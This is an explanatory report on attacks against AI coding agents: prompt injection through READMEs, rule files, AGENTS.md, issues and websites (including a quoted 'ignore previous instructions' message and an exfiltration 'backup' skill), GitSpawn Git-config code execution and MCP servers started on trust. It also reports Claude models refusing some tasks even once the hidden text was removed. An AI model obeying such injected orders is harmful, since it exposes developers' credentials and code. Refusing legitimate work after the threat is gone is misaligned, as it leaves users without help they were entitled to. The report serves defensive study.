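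The attacker stored the harmful command in DNS, the system that translates web addresses and can also hold short pieces of text. The repository never contained the command, so a scan of its files would not have found it. The attacker could replace the command at any time without changing the repository, for example by serving something harmless until reviewers had finished with the project.

Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they say that no scanner or human reviewer could have caught the attack. The script that fetched the value and ran it was in the repository and only a few lines long, so anyone who opened it could have seen that it let an outsider run any command on the machine. Claude Code could have opened it too. How often it would do so is unknown, because Hall and Engelbrecht describe one successful attack and don't give the model or the number of attempts.

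Bagmar and Saraf's agents, by contrast, refused to install a package that was recommended only in an error message. In 0DIN's repository, the setup notes and the error message contained the same command, so an agent that compared them would have found nothing wrong.

A developer working by hand would probably have run that command too, since it was the second step in the setup notes. The attack is more like a poisoned install script than a sentence that only a model would obey, although Hall and Engelbrecht call it indirect prompt injection. The agent adds risk mainly if the developer would have opened the script before running it.

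An approval prompt would have shown only the ordinary initialisation command. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script downloads. Users could then judge what the command would do, though an attacker's server could send one value for the preview and another for the real run.

### AIShellJack and the editors of 2025

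In an earlier study, the attacker's orders had no such connection to the user's task. In 2025 Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack, an automated test with 314 malicious instructions. These covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do once they have access to a system, such as searching for credentials or creating user accounts.

For each test, the program loaded a poisoned rule file into one of five real codebases. A rule file contains standing guidance for an agent, such as a project's coding style. The program then gave the agent a normal coding task and recorded the commands the agent ran. Liu and colleagues tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102, using Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor's automatic model selection.

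The attacks succeeded in 41% to 84% of cases. The codebase's programming language made little difference, and both editors were vulnerable. The agents searched for SSH keys and cloud credentials, changed login settings, and scheduled programs that would give an attacker lasting access.

The agents also corrected mistakes while carrying out the attack. When told to find local cloud credentials, one agent began searching the whole disk, found this inefficient and narrowed the search to the user's home folder. An attacker who uses an agent can describe the goal and leave the details to the model, whereas an ordinary malicious script fails if its author guessed the wrong location.

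Turning off the agent's access to the command line didn't fully solve the problem. An injected instruction could still make the agent write harmful code into the project, and that code would run when the developer ran the program.

A developer working by hand would have escaped almost all of these attacks, because people don't carry out strange instructions they find in a style guide. But the 84% figure is a poor estimate of the danger today, because the tests used mid-2025 versions of Cursor and Copilot with models that are now several generations out of date. Putting the attacks in a rule file also favoured the attacker, since the harness presents that file's contents to the model as guidance to follow.

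### How the place of the text changes the result

Day and colleagues measured how much an order's location in a project affects whether the agent follows it. They tested one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, in one harness, OpenCode 1.14.46, which ran commands without asking for approval. They used 100 open-source projects in ten programming languages. In each session, the user asked the agent to explain what the project did and how its parts fitted together. The project contained an order to run a planted script before doing anything else. The harmless script only printed two markers, which proved that the agent had run it.

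Explaining a project doesn't require running anything, so this order, unlike the one in 0DIN's repository, had nothing to do with the request.

An attack of this kind can fail because the agent never reads the order or because it reads the order and doesn't obey. Day and colleagues call the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file reachability (R), and the share of those sessions in which it then ran the script compliance (C). The attack success rate is the product of the two:

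attack success rate = R × C

In the simplest projects, for example, agents opened the README in 92.1% of sessions and obeyed its instructions in 47.6% of those, or 44% of all sessions.

| Where the order was | Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the README | Simplest projects | 44.0% |
| Top of the README | Moderately complex projects | 34.4% |
| Top of the README | Most complex projects | 26.5% |
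| README | No security rule in the project | 25.7% |
| README | Security rule in the project's AGENTS.md file | 10.2% |
| Source file | Two folder levels down | 38% |
| Source file | Three folder levels down | 24% |
| Source file | Four folder levels down | 8.5% |

A file's depth mattered mostly because agents were less likely to open files deep in the project. They opened the file in 86% of sessions when it was at the second level, where projects usually keep their main code. Agents that reached the order obeyed it about equally often at each level until the fourth.

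The order's position within a file had a different effect. Agents usually read both the top and the bottom of a README. When the order was in plain text, compliance fell from 8% at the top to 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. Day and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read most of a README already treats it as a description of the project. With the imitation markers, compliance instead rose from 6% at the top to 20% at the end.

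Success rates varied between experiments, even on the same ten projects. An order in the README succeeded in about a quarter of sessions in the experiment on security rules, but an order at the top of the README succeeded in well under a tenth of sessions in the experiment on position. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

Day and colleagues conclude from a correlation that developers can protect a codebase by dividing it into many small modules. But the complex projects also differed from the simple ones in other ways, including their language, and the attack succeeded in 22% of sessions with Java projects and 50% of those with Ruby projects. Even if modularity helps, it is of little use against an untrusted repository, because the attacker may have designed the whole project.

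The security rule has a similar limitation. It barred agents from executing scripts, commands or setup helpers from the repository's files, and in 17% of sessions the agent cited it before refusing. But Day and colleagues put it in the project's own AGENTS.md, a file that several harnesses read automatically, and in a stranger's project the stranger writes that file. OpenCode also reads an AGENTS.md from the user's personal configuration folder, which would be a better place for such a rule, though they didn't test it there. A developer would also have to suspend the rule to let the agent set up a project, since most setup instructions involve running something from the repository.

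Day and colleagues regard AGENTS.md as the most dangerous place for an attacker's order, because the harness loads the file at the start of each session and passes it on as trusted instructions. The attacker doesn't have to rely on the agent choosing to open it. They recommend that, before loading these files, harnesses check them for orders to run commands.

### Who writes the text and whose agent reads it

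These experiments show what can happen when an attacker plants an order. To find out how often anyone does, Nakibly and Babo (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026) searched GitHub for hidden text that addresses AI agents. Their census, from November 2026, covers 142.7 million issues (bug reports or requests that users post on a project's page), pull requests and comments, along with the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

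The hidden text is mostly HTML comments, which GitHub stores but doesn't display. A person viewing the page sees an ordinary bug report, while an agent that receives the raw text also gets the hidden text.

Whose agent is at risk depends on where the text is. Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue, and the agents that read it usually belong to the project's maintainers. Many maintainers run agents in automated build systems with access to the project's passwords and tokens, which makes those agents attractive targets. A README is written by the maintainers and read by visitors' agents, including those of developers who download a stranger's project and ask an agent to set it up. The README figures therefore matter more for the risk of running untrusted code.

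Most of the hidden text was harmless. Of the 142.7 million items, 4.9 million contained hidden text, mostly notes to human editors and marks left by software. Two language models, used one after the other, narrowed these down to 13,141. Of those, 7,890 were excluded because the text came from the project's own templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. People then reviewed the remaining 5,251 one by one.

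The table shows what they found. The first column counts individual items and the second counts repositories.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues, pull requests and comments | READMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 80 |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 23 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 4 |

The human review was essential because the second model had labelled 1,019 of the items as attacks, and only 32 of them were. The other 11 attacks were among the items it had labelled as steering what an agent writes.

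The 43 attacks work out to about one per 3.3 million items. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and 19 were aimed at repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Some attackers had studied their targets closely enough to use the real names of an agent's tools.

Issues can also put developers at risk when they send agents to work on other people's repositories. One account posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on it to star all the account's projects, follow the account and copy the repository before fixing the problem. A developer who sent an agent to help with one of these projects could have ended up promoting a stranger's account. These instructions were only a nuisance, but the same method would work for more harmful ones.

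### Attacks in READMEs

The four README attacks were two distinct attacks, each found in an original repository and a renamed copy. The lead developer of omron-subnet had added an encoded message to its README telling language models to ignore their previous instructions and buy a cryptocurrency token. The message could do harm only through an agent that could spend money.

The other was in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a project for training an AI model. Its README told any coding agent to download the data, start a container and train the model from start to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Nakibly and Babo count this as an attack because it removes the user's chance to object, though it may have been a misguided attempt at convenience. Neither README contained instructions to steal credentials or install malware.

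Invisible characters, another way to hide instructions, were rare. They appeared in 1,777 of the two million READMEs, nearly always for legitimate reasons such as displaying emoji or writing Persian. Only one README used them to instruct agents, and the instruction was to praise a particular contributor.

An attacker has little reason to wait until a malicious project is among the two million most popular on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo therefore also examined the READMEs of 250,000 repositories created between 16 and 22 October 2026, regardless of popularity. They found no attacks and concluded that attackers don't operate in obscure new repositories.

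The sample is too small to support this conclusion. Four attacks in two million popular repositories is a rate of two per million. At that rate, 250,000 repositories would contain half an attack on average, and a search would find none about 60% of the time. Finding none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 12 per million, six times the rate in popular repositories. The sample also covers only one week, and Nakibly and Babo classified the text with a newer and stricter model than before. The result does rule out hidden orders being common in new READMEs.

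### Replaying the attacks on newer models

Nakibly and Babo also tested whether the 43 attacks from issues and pull requests would work. They gave each one to five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They set up each model as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools recorded the model's requests without carrying them out.

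Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out any of the 43 attacks. It carried out eight (19%), one of them only in part. These were four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets and four of the eight attempts to make an agent give a false verdict on an issue. With the HTML comments removed, it carried out none of the attacks.

The Claude models often returned no answer. Opus did this for 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet for 16. These refusals stop the attack but leave the user's job undone, and some continued after the hidden text was gone. Sonnet pointed out the injection in 24 cases, Haiku in 12 and GPT-5.6 Terra in only three. Terra otherwise went on with the legitimate task and ignored the orders.

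None of the five models obeyed any of the 16 attacks meant to use an agent for a side job, such as the requests for stars. All 16 were addressed to any coding agent that read them, so they are the closest match to what a visitor's agent would encounter. The replay didn't include the four README attacks.

With only 43 attacks and one response to each, a model that obeyed none could still have a true rate of obeying of up to about 8%. Some attacks need several steps, and the replay covered only the first. Real harnesses also give their models different instructions, which could raise or lower that rate.

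Models have probably become safer, but the gap between these results and AIShellJack's 84% doesn't show by how much, because the two experiments differ in more than the models. AIShellJack put its instructions in a rule file, which an agent has good reason to follow, while the census attacks were in bug reports from outsiders. AIShellJack's agents also worked in real editors, where they could make several attempts. To measure progress, researchers would have to run AIShellJack's tests on current products.

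Removing HTML comments can also disrupt the many projects that use them to coordinate their agents, so Nakibly and Babo advise maintainers to remove only what outsiders have written. A visitor could be stricter, because no README in the census used hidden text to coordinate a project's own agents. But a filter for HTML comments does not remove orders written in visible text.

### What the census could not see

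The census would have missed 0DIN's repository, because the repository's setup notes were visible to everyone. Nakibly and Babo acknowledge that the census also left out code, commit messages and rule files. AIShellJack put its instructions in rule files, which Day and colleagues consider the most dangerous place for them.

At least one attacker has used a rule file. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that in October 2026 the company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for the agent to install an npm package known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any of the code ran but couldn't determine how the file got there.

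Forever Security says a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports that in the company's tests, Codex obeyed similar files in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half. These rates are far higher than those in the replay, which fits the idea that where an order appears matters as much as its wording. However, they come from a security company's tests of its own discovery. A developer who saves a recruiter's project in Downloads should at least move it to an empty folder before starting an agent.

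Developers also import guidance for agents from public collections of "skills". Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from the largest collections. It found critical security problems in 13.4% of them, including credential theft and backdoors. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. A security problem isn't always an attack, but malicious instructions still seem to be much more common in files published for agents to follow than in READMEs.

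The census also excluded private repositories. A fake recruiter can invite one candidate to a private project and delete it after the interview. Mitiga described a coding test that hid orders to a Cursor agent in its README and agent guidance files, and a lure of that kind might exist for only a few days. Nakibly and Babo collected the popular READMEs in June 2026, so they would have missed anything that owners had removed by then or added later.

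Attacks in issues tend to last longer. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged, and only one attacked project had removed the item. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old bug reports for background can still find the order months later.

The language models that sorted the hidden text may also have missed some attacks. The human reviewers corrected false alarms but never saw the items that the models had discarded. For all these reasons, the figures are minimum counts of attempts to give orders to agents. They also don't measure how many repositories are malicious in general, because malicious code can work without instructions to an agent, as does the Contagious Interview code that Trend Micro found in hundreds of repositories.

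### Websites that ask agents for a copy of the project

Agents also take instructions from websites. They often look up documentation while setting up a project, and the project's author can choose which pages to link to. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a model may interpret hidden or manipulated instructions in web pages as commands.

On 5 December 2026 Unit 42 reported that 531 websites were serving the same file of instructions for coding agents, according to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*. The file was at an address where agents often look for a simplified version of a web page. It was presented as a skill for continuous backups, and its instructions were to send the project's complete Git history to an outside server.

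The text was in plain view and did not look threatening. It included sensible advice, such as never committing secrets and asking the user before changing an existing connection to a server. It also recommended making a backup at the start of each session, after important changes and before reporting that the work was complete. An agent that followed the backup advice would have kept sending new code to the attacker.

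A project's Git history can contain more than its current files, including passwords that a developer committed by mistake and later deleted. The danger is to the developer's own work. No malware has to run on the machine, so antivirus software may have nothing to detect.

The 531 sites were probably not independent. Of the 523 with a recorded server address, 521 were in two neighbouring ranges belonging to one hosting company, which suggests a single operator or a shared tool. Most of the sites were of little value, such as unused or gambling domains, but 20 were among the million most popular websites. The backup server's domain was registered only on 1 November.

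Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent followed the instructions or how long the sites had been serving them, and it hadn't connected to the server. There is no known victim, but the attack is plausible, since agents at large companies had already installed unknown packages named in website guides for language models.

A developer working by hand would be unlikely to find this file, and would have to decide to send the whole project to an unknown company. According to the file, its server was open and the stored code was not protected by a login, which should put off anyone looking for a backup service. Abbi Labs advises developers to check which servers their projects are connected to, and to make agents ask before adding a server or sending code to one. A user could recognise a request to upload a project to an unfamiliar address as suspicious, unlike the setup command in 0DIN's repository.

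## Code that runs as soon as an agent opens a folder

The GitSpawn flaws let an attacker's program start before the model had done anything, whereas a hidden instruction works only if a model reads and follows it. The security company Manifold Security published the flaws on 1 September 2026. It found eight in seven command-line agents: Claude Code (two flaws), Codex, Cursor, xAI's Grok Build, Alibaba's Qwen Code, goose and Hermes Agent. It also found the same pattern in agents it didn't name, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

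### How a status check starts a program

Git keeps a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project, along with a settings file for that copy. Some of these settings name a program for Git to run. Most of the GitSpawn flaws involve a setting that names a helper program to tell Git which files have changed. A developer can use this helper to avoid the slow work of checking every file in a large project. Git runs it during many ordinary operations, including when someone asks for the project's status. Git doesn't check what the helper does, so an attacker who controls the settings can put any command there.

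When a session starts, the agent's harness usually calls Git in the background, without being told to, to find out which branch the developer is on and which files have changed. Git then starts the attacker's program with all the developer's permissions. No approval prompt appears, because the call came from the harness and not from the model. OpenAI's description of the Codex flaw, in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), confirms that the program also ran outside Codex's sandbox.

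In Claude Code, the program ran before the developer had accepted the trust prompt, so refusing would not have stopped it. The Hacker News reports the same for Hermes Agent, but according to VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2*, the program started once the user sent a message. Qwen Code ran it before the user had logged in, and Grok Build ran it at the first keystroke. In goose, the user had to request a code review, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), the program started before goose contacted a model. A more careful model would not have stopped the program in any of these cases.

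### Why the project has to arrive as a folder

Developers usually get a project from GitHub by cloning it, which means asking Git to download a copy. Git writes a new settings file for the copy instead of transferring the original, so neither cloning a hostile project nor downloading later updates through Git delivers the attacker's settings. The attacker has to send the project as files with the hidden Git folder included, for example in a zip archive, in a synced folder or on a USB stick. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) points out that Manifold used zip files in all its demonstrations. An archive of the source code without the Git folder can't carry this attack.

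Attackers have many pretexts for sending a project as a folder. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) mentions a client who wants a codebase reviewed, a contractor handing over finished work, an archive attached to a support request, and a job applicant submitting a coding test, in which case the target is the employer. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) adds that web agencies usually receive old client sites as folders because the client never had a repository address.

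The Contagious Interview attackers deliver some of their tests as archives, so they could add hostile Git settings to those without changing the story they tell candidates. This wouldn't work for tests that candidates clone from GitHub or Bitbucket.

The rule about cloning has an exception. In *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, Steven showed in 2022 that an attacker can put a second repository, stored in a stripped-down form called a bare repository, in a subfolder of an ordinary project. Cloning the project copies the second repository and its settings. Checking the status from the top of the project is safe, but checking it inside the subfolder starts the helper. Git added a protection against these embedded repositories in October 2022, but users have to turn it on.

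### Eight flaws and their fixes

The table draws on the vendors' public records and on Manifold's findings, as reported by The Hacker News, paddo, and grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*. All dates are in 2026.

| Agent | Reported | Fixed | Status on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | 26 June | About 29 June, in 2.1.196 | Fixed |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | 15 July | No fix at publication | Open in 2.1.252 |
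| Codex CLI | Date unknown | Date unknown, in 0.131.0 | Fixed |
| Cursor | June or July | Date unknown | Fixed |
| goose | 13 July | By 10 August, in 1.44.0 | Fixed |
| Qwen Code | 7 July | No fix at publication | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | 14 July | No fix at publication | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | 20 July | 2 September, in the source code | Open in 0.21.0 |

OpenAI probably fixed Codex months before the disclosure, since the version numbers of its desktop app look like dates and the first fixed version would correspond to 19 May. On 1 September OpenAI published records for three flaws of this kind, each involving a different Git setting, and credited three unrelated research groups. One flaw came from the hacking contest Pwn2Own, and OpenAI received the report on 2 June, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting*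 (2026).

The developers of Hermes Agent didn't respond to Manifold's six attempts to contact them, but they added a fix to the source code the day after publication. HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* warned at the time that no numbered release contained the fix yet, so users who installed the newest release were still exposed.

No public account after September appears to show whether Alibaba has fixed Qwen Code or xAI has fixed Grok Build. xAI had closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of one from 1 July, which it had already closed as "informative", a label vendors use for reports they don't consider security problems.

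The status of the second Claude Code flaw in December is also unclear. In September grith found that versions 2.1.263, 2.1.265 and 2.1.266 override the file-monitor setting when they call Git. But the cloud review flaw uses another setting, which Manifold has kept secret, so grith's finding doesn't show that Anthropic has fixed it. On 28 September Digital Matters recommended version 2.1.265 or later but still described one route as unresolved.

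Users can't easily answer such questions from Claude Code's release notes. paddo found no mention of Git or the trust prompt in the entries for the versions with the earlier fixes, or for any version after 2.1.196 up to early September. paddo also tested version 2.1.259 and found the startup flaw fixed, at least when Claude Code ran a single request without an interactive session.

### An old flaw in code editors

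The same weakness had affected code editors years before. Steven found in 2021 that VS Code, several JetBrains editors and others ran Git as soon as a user opened a folder. In December 2021 Microsoft changed VS Code so that its Git features stay off until the user trusts the folder. The public record of the flaw, OSV's *CVE-2021-43891* (2021), is dated 15 December. JetBrains made a similar change that month, but GitHub's Atom editor never received a fix.

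VS Code's fix didn't cover every extension. Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, later found that the GitLens extension ran its own Git commands in untrusted folders, so the payload from 2021 worked again.

Git's maintainers told Steven that they had no plans to change how Git treats dangerous settings in a project. They regard such settings as features, and many developers have legitimate uses for them. So every program that calls Git automatically has to protect its own users.

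Anthropic has had to fix several flaws that let a project run programs before Claude Code's trust prompt. Sonar published its findings about them on 30 April 2026, but Anthropic had already fixed them by 16 December 2025. The first fix, in November, stopped Claude Code from checking the project's status before the prompt. Nizry explains in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Claude Code still ran five other Git commands before the prompt. One read the project's history, and a hostile project could make Git check signatures on that history with a program the attacker chose. Anthropic fixed this too, along with a separate flaw that let Claude Code's own project settings start programs before the prompt.

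The original problem then returned in version 2.1.193, which Anthropic released on 25 June 2026. Manifold found that this version ran the file-monitor helper at startup again. Anthropic fixed the problem about three days after Manifold reported it. Manifold's report duplicated one that another researcher submitted the same day.

Anthropic hasn't published an explanation, but paddo offers a plausible one. VS Code doesn't call Git until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code seems to call Git without waiting and override the dangerous settings each time, so every new feature that uses Git needs the same overrides. Anthropic added the cloud review command after the flaws Sonar found were fixed, and the command's overrides missed one setting.

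Such a list is hard to complete. Steven quotes a 2017 warning on the Git mailing list that developers who tried to mark individual settings as unsafe would probably miss some. The Hermes fix had to protect ten places where the agent called Git automatically. A project can name two kinds of program for displaying changes, and the fix's tests showed that disabling one kind left the other working.

Waiting for trust avoids this problem only until the user accepts the prompt, after which the project's settings may take effect anyway.

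### Cursor flaws that survive a clone

Two other flaws in Cursor show that cloning doesn't protect a developer from every attack at startup. The first involved worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project. Cursor can start an agent in a new worktree so that it doesn't disturb the developer's own files. A new worktree has no build output, so Cursor runs setup commands, which it took from a configuration file in the project. Cloning copies that file along with the rest of the project.

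According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor ran the commands before asking whether the developer trusted the project. It also ran them outside the sandbox, even if the developer had turned the sandbox on. Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July 2026, and three days later Cursor changed it so that the commands ran only after the developer trusted the project. The commands still ran outside the sandbox when Manifold published its findings on 10 August.

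Cursor closed the report as informative and published no advisory. One of its reasons was that the victim has to clone or open an attacker's project. Manifold replied that cloning projects is what the product is for, and that Cursor had treated a similar flaw in 2025 as a serious vulnerability. Without an advisory, users of older versions may not know they need to update.

Creating a worktree by hand would not have run these commands, because only Cursor reads commands from that file. The flaw therefore depended entirely on the agent, but it affected only people who used this option.

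The security company Novee found the second flaw, apparently the one recorded as CVE-2026-26268. CSO reports that an attacker could use prompt injection to make Cursor's agent change poorly protected Git settings. The next relevant Git operation would then run the attacker's code outside the sandbox. Unlike GitSpawn, this attack works only if the model follows the injected instructions, but the attacker doesn't have to deliver a Git folder with malicious settings. Cursor has fixed the flaw.

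According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code has also had a flaw that let a hostile cloned project pass as a folder the developer had already trusted and start programs without the trust prompt. The attacker had to know or guess the trusted folder's location on the developer's machine.

### What the agent adds

A developer can trigger the GitSpawn helper without an agent by running a single ordinary Git command. Both grith and paddo checked the status of a prepared project by hand, and the helper ran. Some developers use tools that show the current project's status beside the cursor in their terminal, and Steven found that with several of these tools, just entering the folder ran the helper.

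Ordinary editors also still had the flaw in 2026. Vulners' *CVE-2026-44465* reports that versions of Zed before 0.227.1 ran the helper even in untrusted mode. Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Arbitrary code execution via untrusted git repository configuration* describes the same problem in versions up to 1.69.0 of Theia, a platform for building editors.

A vulnerable agent adds little risk for a developer who opens the folder in VS Code, trusts it and follows the README. VS Code calls Git once the developer trusts the folder, so the helper would run anyway. An attacker could also target this developer with an install script, which doesn't need any Git settings.

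The agent makes more difference to a careful developer's risk. Someone who opens the project in VS Code's Restricted Mode and only reads the files is safe from this attack. If the same person starts a vulnerable agent in the folder to ask whether the project contains malware, the malware may run before the agent processes the question. Some candidates who received fake coding tests asked Claude Code to check the project before they installed anything. This protected them from those tests, but it could have infected their computers if the project had come as an archive with hostile Git settings.

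Telling the agent not to run anything wouldn't help, because the harness calls Git regardless of the request. Limiting the model to reading files wouldn't help either. Another candidate was better protected because they used a rented, disposable server, so the helper would have run there instead of on their own computer.

### Checking a project before opening it

Turning off the file-monitor setting in the user's personal Git configuration, as Heaton recommends, doesn't stop GitSpawn because a project's own settings take priority, a problem Digital Matters points out. In grith's tests, Git's optional protection against buried repositories didn't stop the attack either. Overriding the file-monitor setting in the Git command itself did stop it, but users can't control the commands an agent's harness runs at startup.

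Updating the agent removes the flaws that its vendor has fixed. When a project arrives as files, the safest option is to ignore that copy and clone the project from a trusted source. If no such source exists, the developer can delete the hidden Git folder before opening the project in an agent or editor, but this also deletes the project's history. Reading the settings file in a plain text editor instead preserves the history, but HOL warns that a file without the best-known dangerous settings can still be unsafe.

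### No known victims

There is no confirmed case of an attacker using GitSpawn. CraftedSignal's *Arbitrary Code Execution in AI Coding Agents via Git Configuration* (2026) labels the flaws as exploited but doesn't name an incident. Heaton, however, found no reports of exploitation by 9 September, HOL found none for Hermes Agent, and OpenCVE lists only demonstration code for the main Codex flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590*, based on data from 1 December, reports no attacks using a related Codex flaw. CSO found no sign that anyone had used the Cursor flaw Novee discovered.

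Attackers may have had little reason to use these flaws, since an install script also works on people without a vulnerable agent and doesn't require an archive. But a real attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because the program starts during a routine status check and leaves no trace in the agent's conversation. Criminals have already planted other startup files for coding agents. Five of Manifold's eight reports described flaws the vendors had already found themselves or heard about from others, so these flaws were not especially hard to find.

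## What a developer agrees to by trusting a folder

Anthropic fixed several startup flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer to accept the trust prompt before acting on a project's configuration files. Accepting the prompt can still start programs that the project's author chose, and the prompt may not mention them. *TrustFall*, a report by Utevsky that the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026, demonstrated this in Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the command-line version of Cursor.

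### What starts after the developer accepts

The programs are called MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools, such as a database or GitHub. Despite the name, an MCP server is often an ordinary program that the harness starts on the developer's computer. A project can include a file that defines its servers, so everyone on a team gets the same tools.

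Utevsky examined Claude Code most closely, in version 2.1.129. The attacker needs two small configuration files, one that defines a server and one that approves it in advance on the developer's behalf. When the developer accepts the trust prompt, the server starts outside any sandbox with all the developer's rights, before the model has done anything. It can also keep a connection open to the attacker.

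Both files arrive with a normal clone, unlike the malicious Git settings in GitSpawn. The attacker can write the whole program into the configuration, which leaves no separate script for a scanner to find. The attacker can also give the server an ordinary-sounding name such as "linter". Claude Code then shows its usual screen, with no sign that the server is running.

A project could also approve particular actions in advance, including the use of a server's tools. This is less direct, because nothing happens until the model calls the tool.

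### What each prompt told the developer

All four products preselected the option to trust the folder, so a developer could accept by pressing Enter. They differed in how much information they showed the developer first.

| Product | Warned about MCP servers | Listed the servers | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
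| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt included a warning that the project's server file could run code. Developers could trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse. The new prompt had neither the warning nor the option to trust the folder with its servers off. It began, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and included a notice that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

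### Check Point's earlier findings

Anthropic added an explicit warning only in 2025, after a security report. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they found in Claude Code while working for the security company Check Point. All three could be exploited through configuration files inside a project.

| What a project could do | When it happened | Reported | Fixed | Anthropic's change |
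|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands through a hook | After the developer accepted the prompt | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Clearer warning |
| Start an MCP server | Before the developer could read the prompt | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | Servers wait for approval |
| Send the developer's Anthropic key to an attacker | Before the developer answered the prompt | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No requests before approval |

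The hook flaw closely resembles TrustFall. A project could define a hook that ran at the start of every session. According to the prompt at the time, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Donenfeld and Vanunu took this to mean that Claude Code would ask again before running anything, but the hook ran as soon as they accepted. The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 for this flaw, although Anthropic mainly improved the warning in response.

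The MCP flaw relied on the same advance approval as TrustFall, but the server started before the developer answered the startup prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu saw their test program open on top of the unanswered prompt. The flaw's public description, as reproduced by the security company Miggo, attributes the flaw to a bug in that prompt. Anthropic's fix made the servers wait for the developer's answer. According to Utevsky, the fix still let a project approve its own servers, which was the weakness TrustFall used.

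The third flaw let a project change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, without running a program. Each request included the developer's secret key for Anthropic's service. With the key, an attacker could run up charges, or read and delete files that the developer's colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Donenfeld and Vanunu say that, since the fix, Claude Code sends nothing until the developer accepts the prompt, while Utevsky says that a project can no longer change the address at all. If Anthropic made only the first change, accepting the prompt could still give the key away.

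### Whether accepting the prompt is consent

According to Utevsky, Anthropic declined the TrustFall report as outside its threat model because a developer who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration, including its MCP servers. By that reasoning, starting a server is a flaw only if it happens before the developer accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published the same month, is consistent with this position. It describes the remedy for several earlier flaws as ignoring a project's configuration until the user accepts the prompt.

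Good arguments support this position. The prompt asks whether the developer created or trusts the project, and for a stranger's project the truthful answer is no. A developer who says yes and then installs the dependencies and runs the tests gives the project's author several more chances to run code, so blocking MCP servers would protect few of these developers. A longer warning might not help much either. An attacker chooses the server's name, so a list like Gemini CLI's can make a malicious server look like a routine tool. Teams that use MCP servers legitimately would also see the warning on every new project and might soon stop reading it.

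Utevsky accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary where it likes, but argues that people can't consent to something they don't know about. The prompt is also misleading about what they are accepting. It refers to files "here", meaning in the folder, but an MCP server can read anything in the developer's account. It also describes what Claude Code will be able to do, although the server acts on its own.

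Claude Code's treatment of another setting supports Utevsky's argument. When a project tried to turn on bypass mode, Claude Code showed a second warning in red, with the refusal preselected. Bypass mode leads to harm only if the model takes a harmful action. A malicious MCP server does its damage without the model, yet Claude Code showed no second warning for it. According to Utevsky, Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the red warning was an extra layer of defence on one of them.

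Anthropic's past practice also seems to conflict with its position. In Donenfeld and Vanunu's account, the hook ran after they had accepted the prompt, and Anthropic still treated the problem as a vulnerability and published an advisory. Anthropic's post describes a hook that ran before the prompt, so Anthropic may be referring to a different report.

Claude Code did what Anthropic designed it to do, and Anthropic can reasonably decline to call that a vulnerability. But developers may not know what they are accepting, and the prompt's wording gives them little chance to find out. Gemini CLI, by contrast, names the servers, and VS Code no longer starts a project's automatic tasks by default when the developer trusts the folder. However, Utevsky compared the wording of the prompts and didn't test how developers respond, so we don't know how many more would refuse if they saw a better one.

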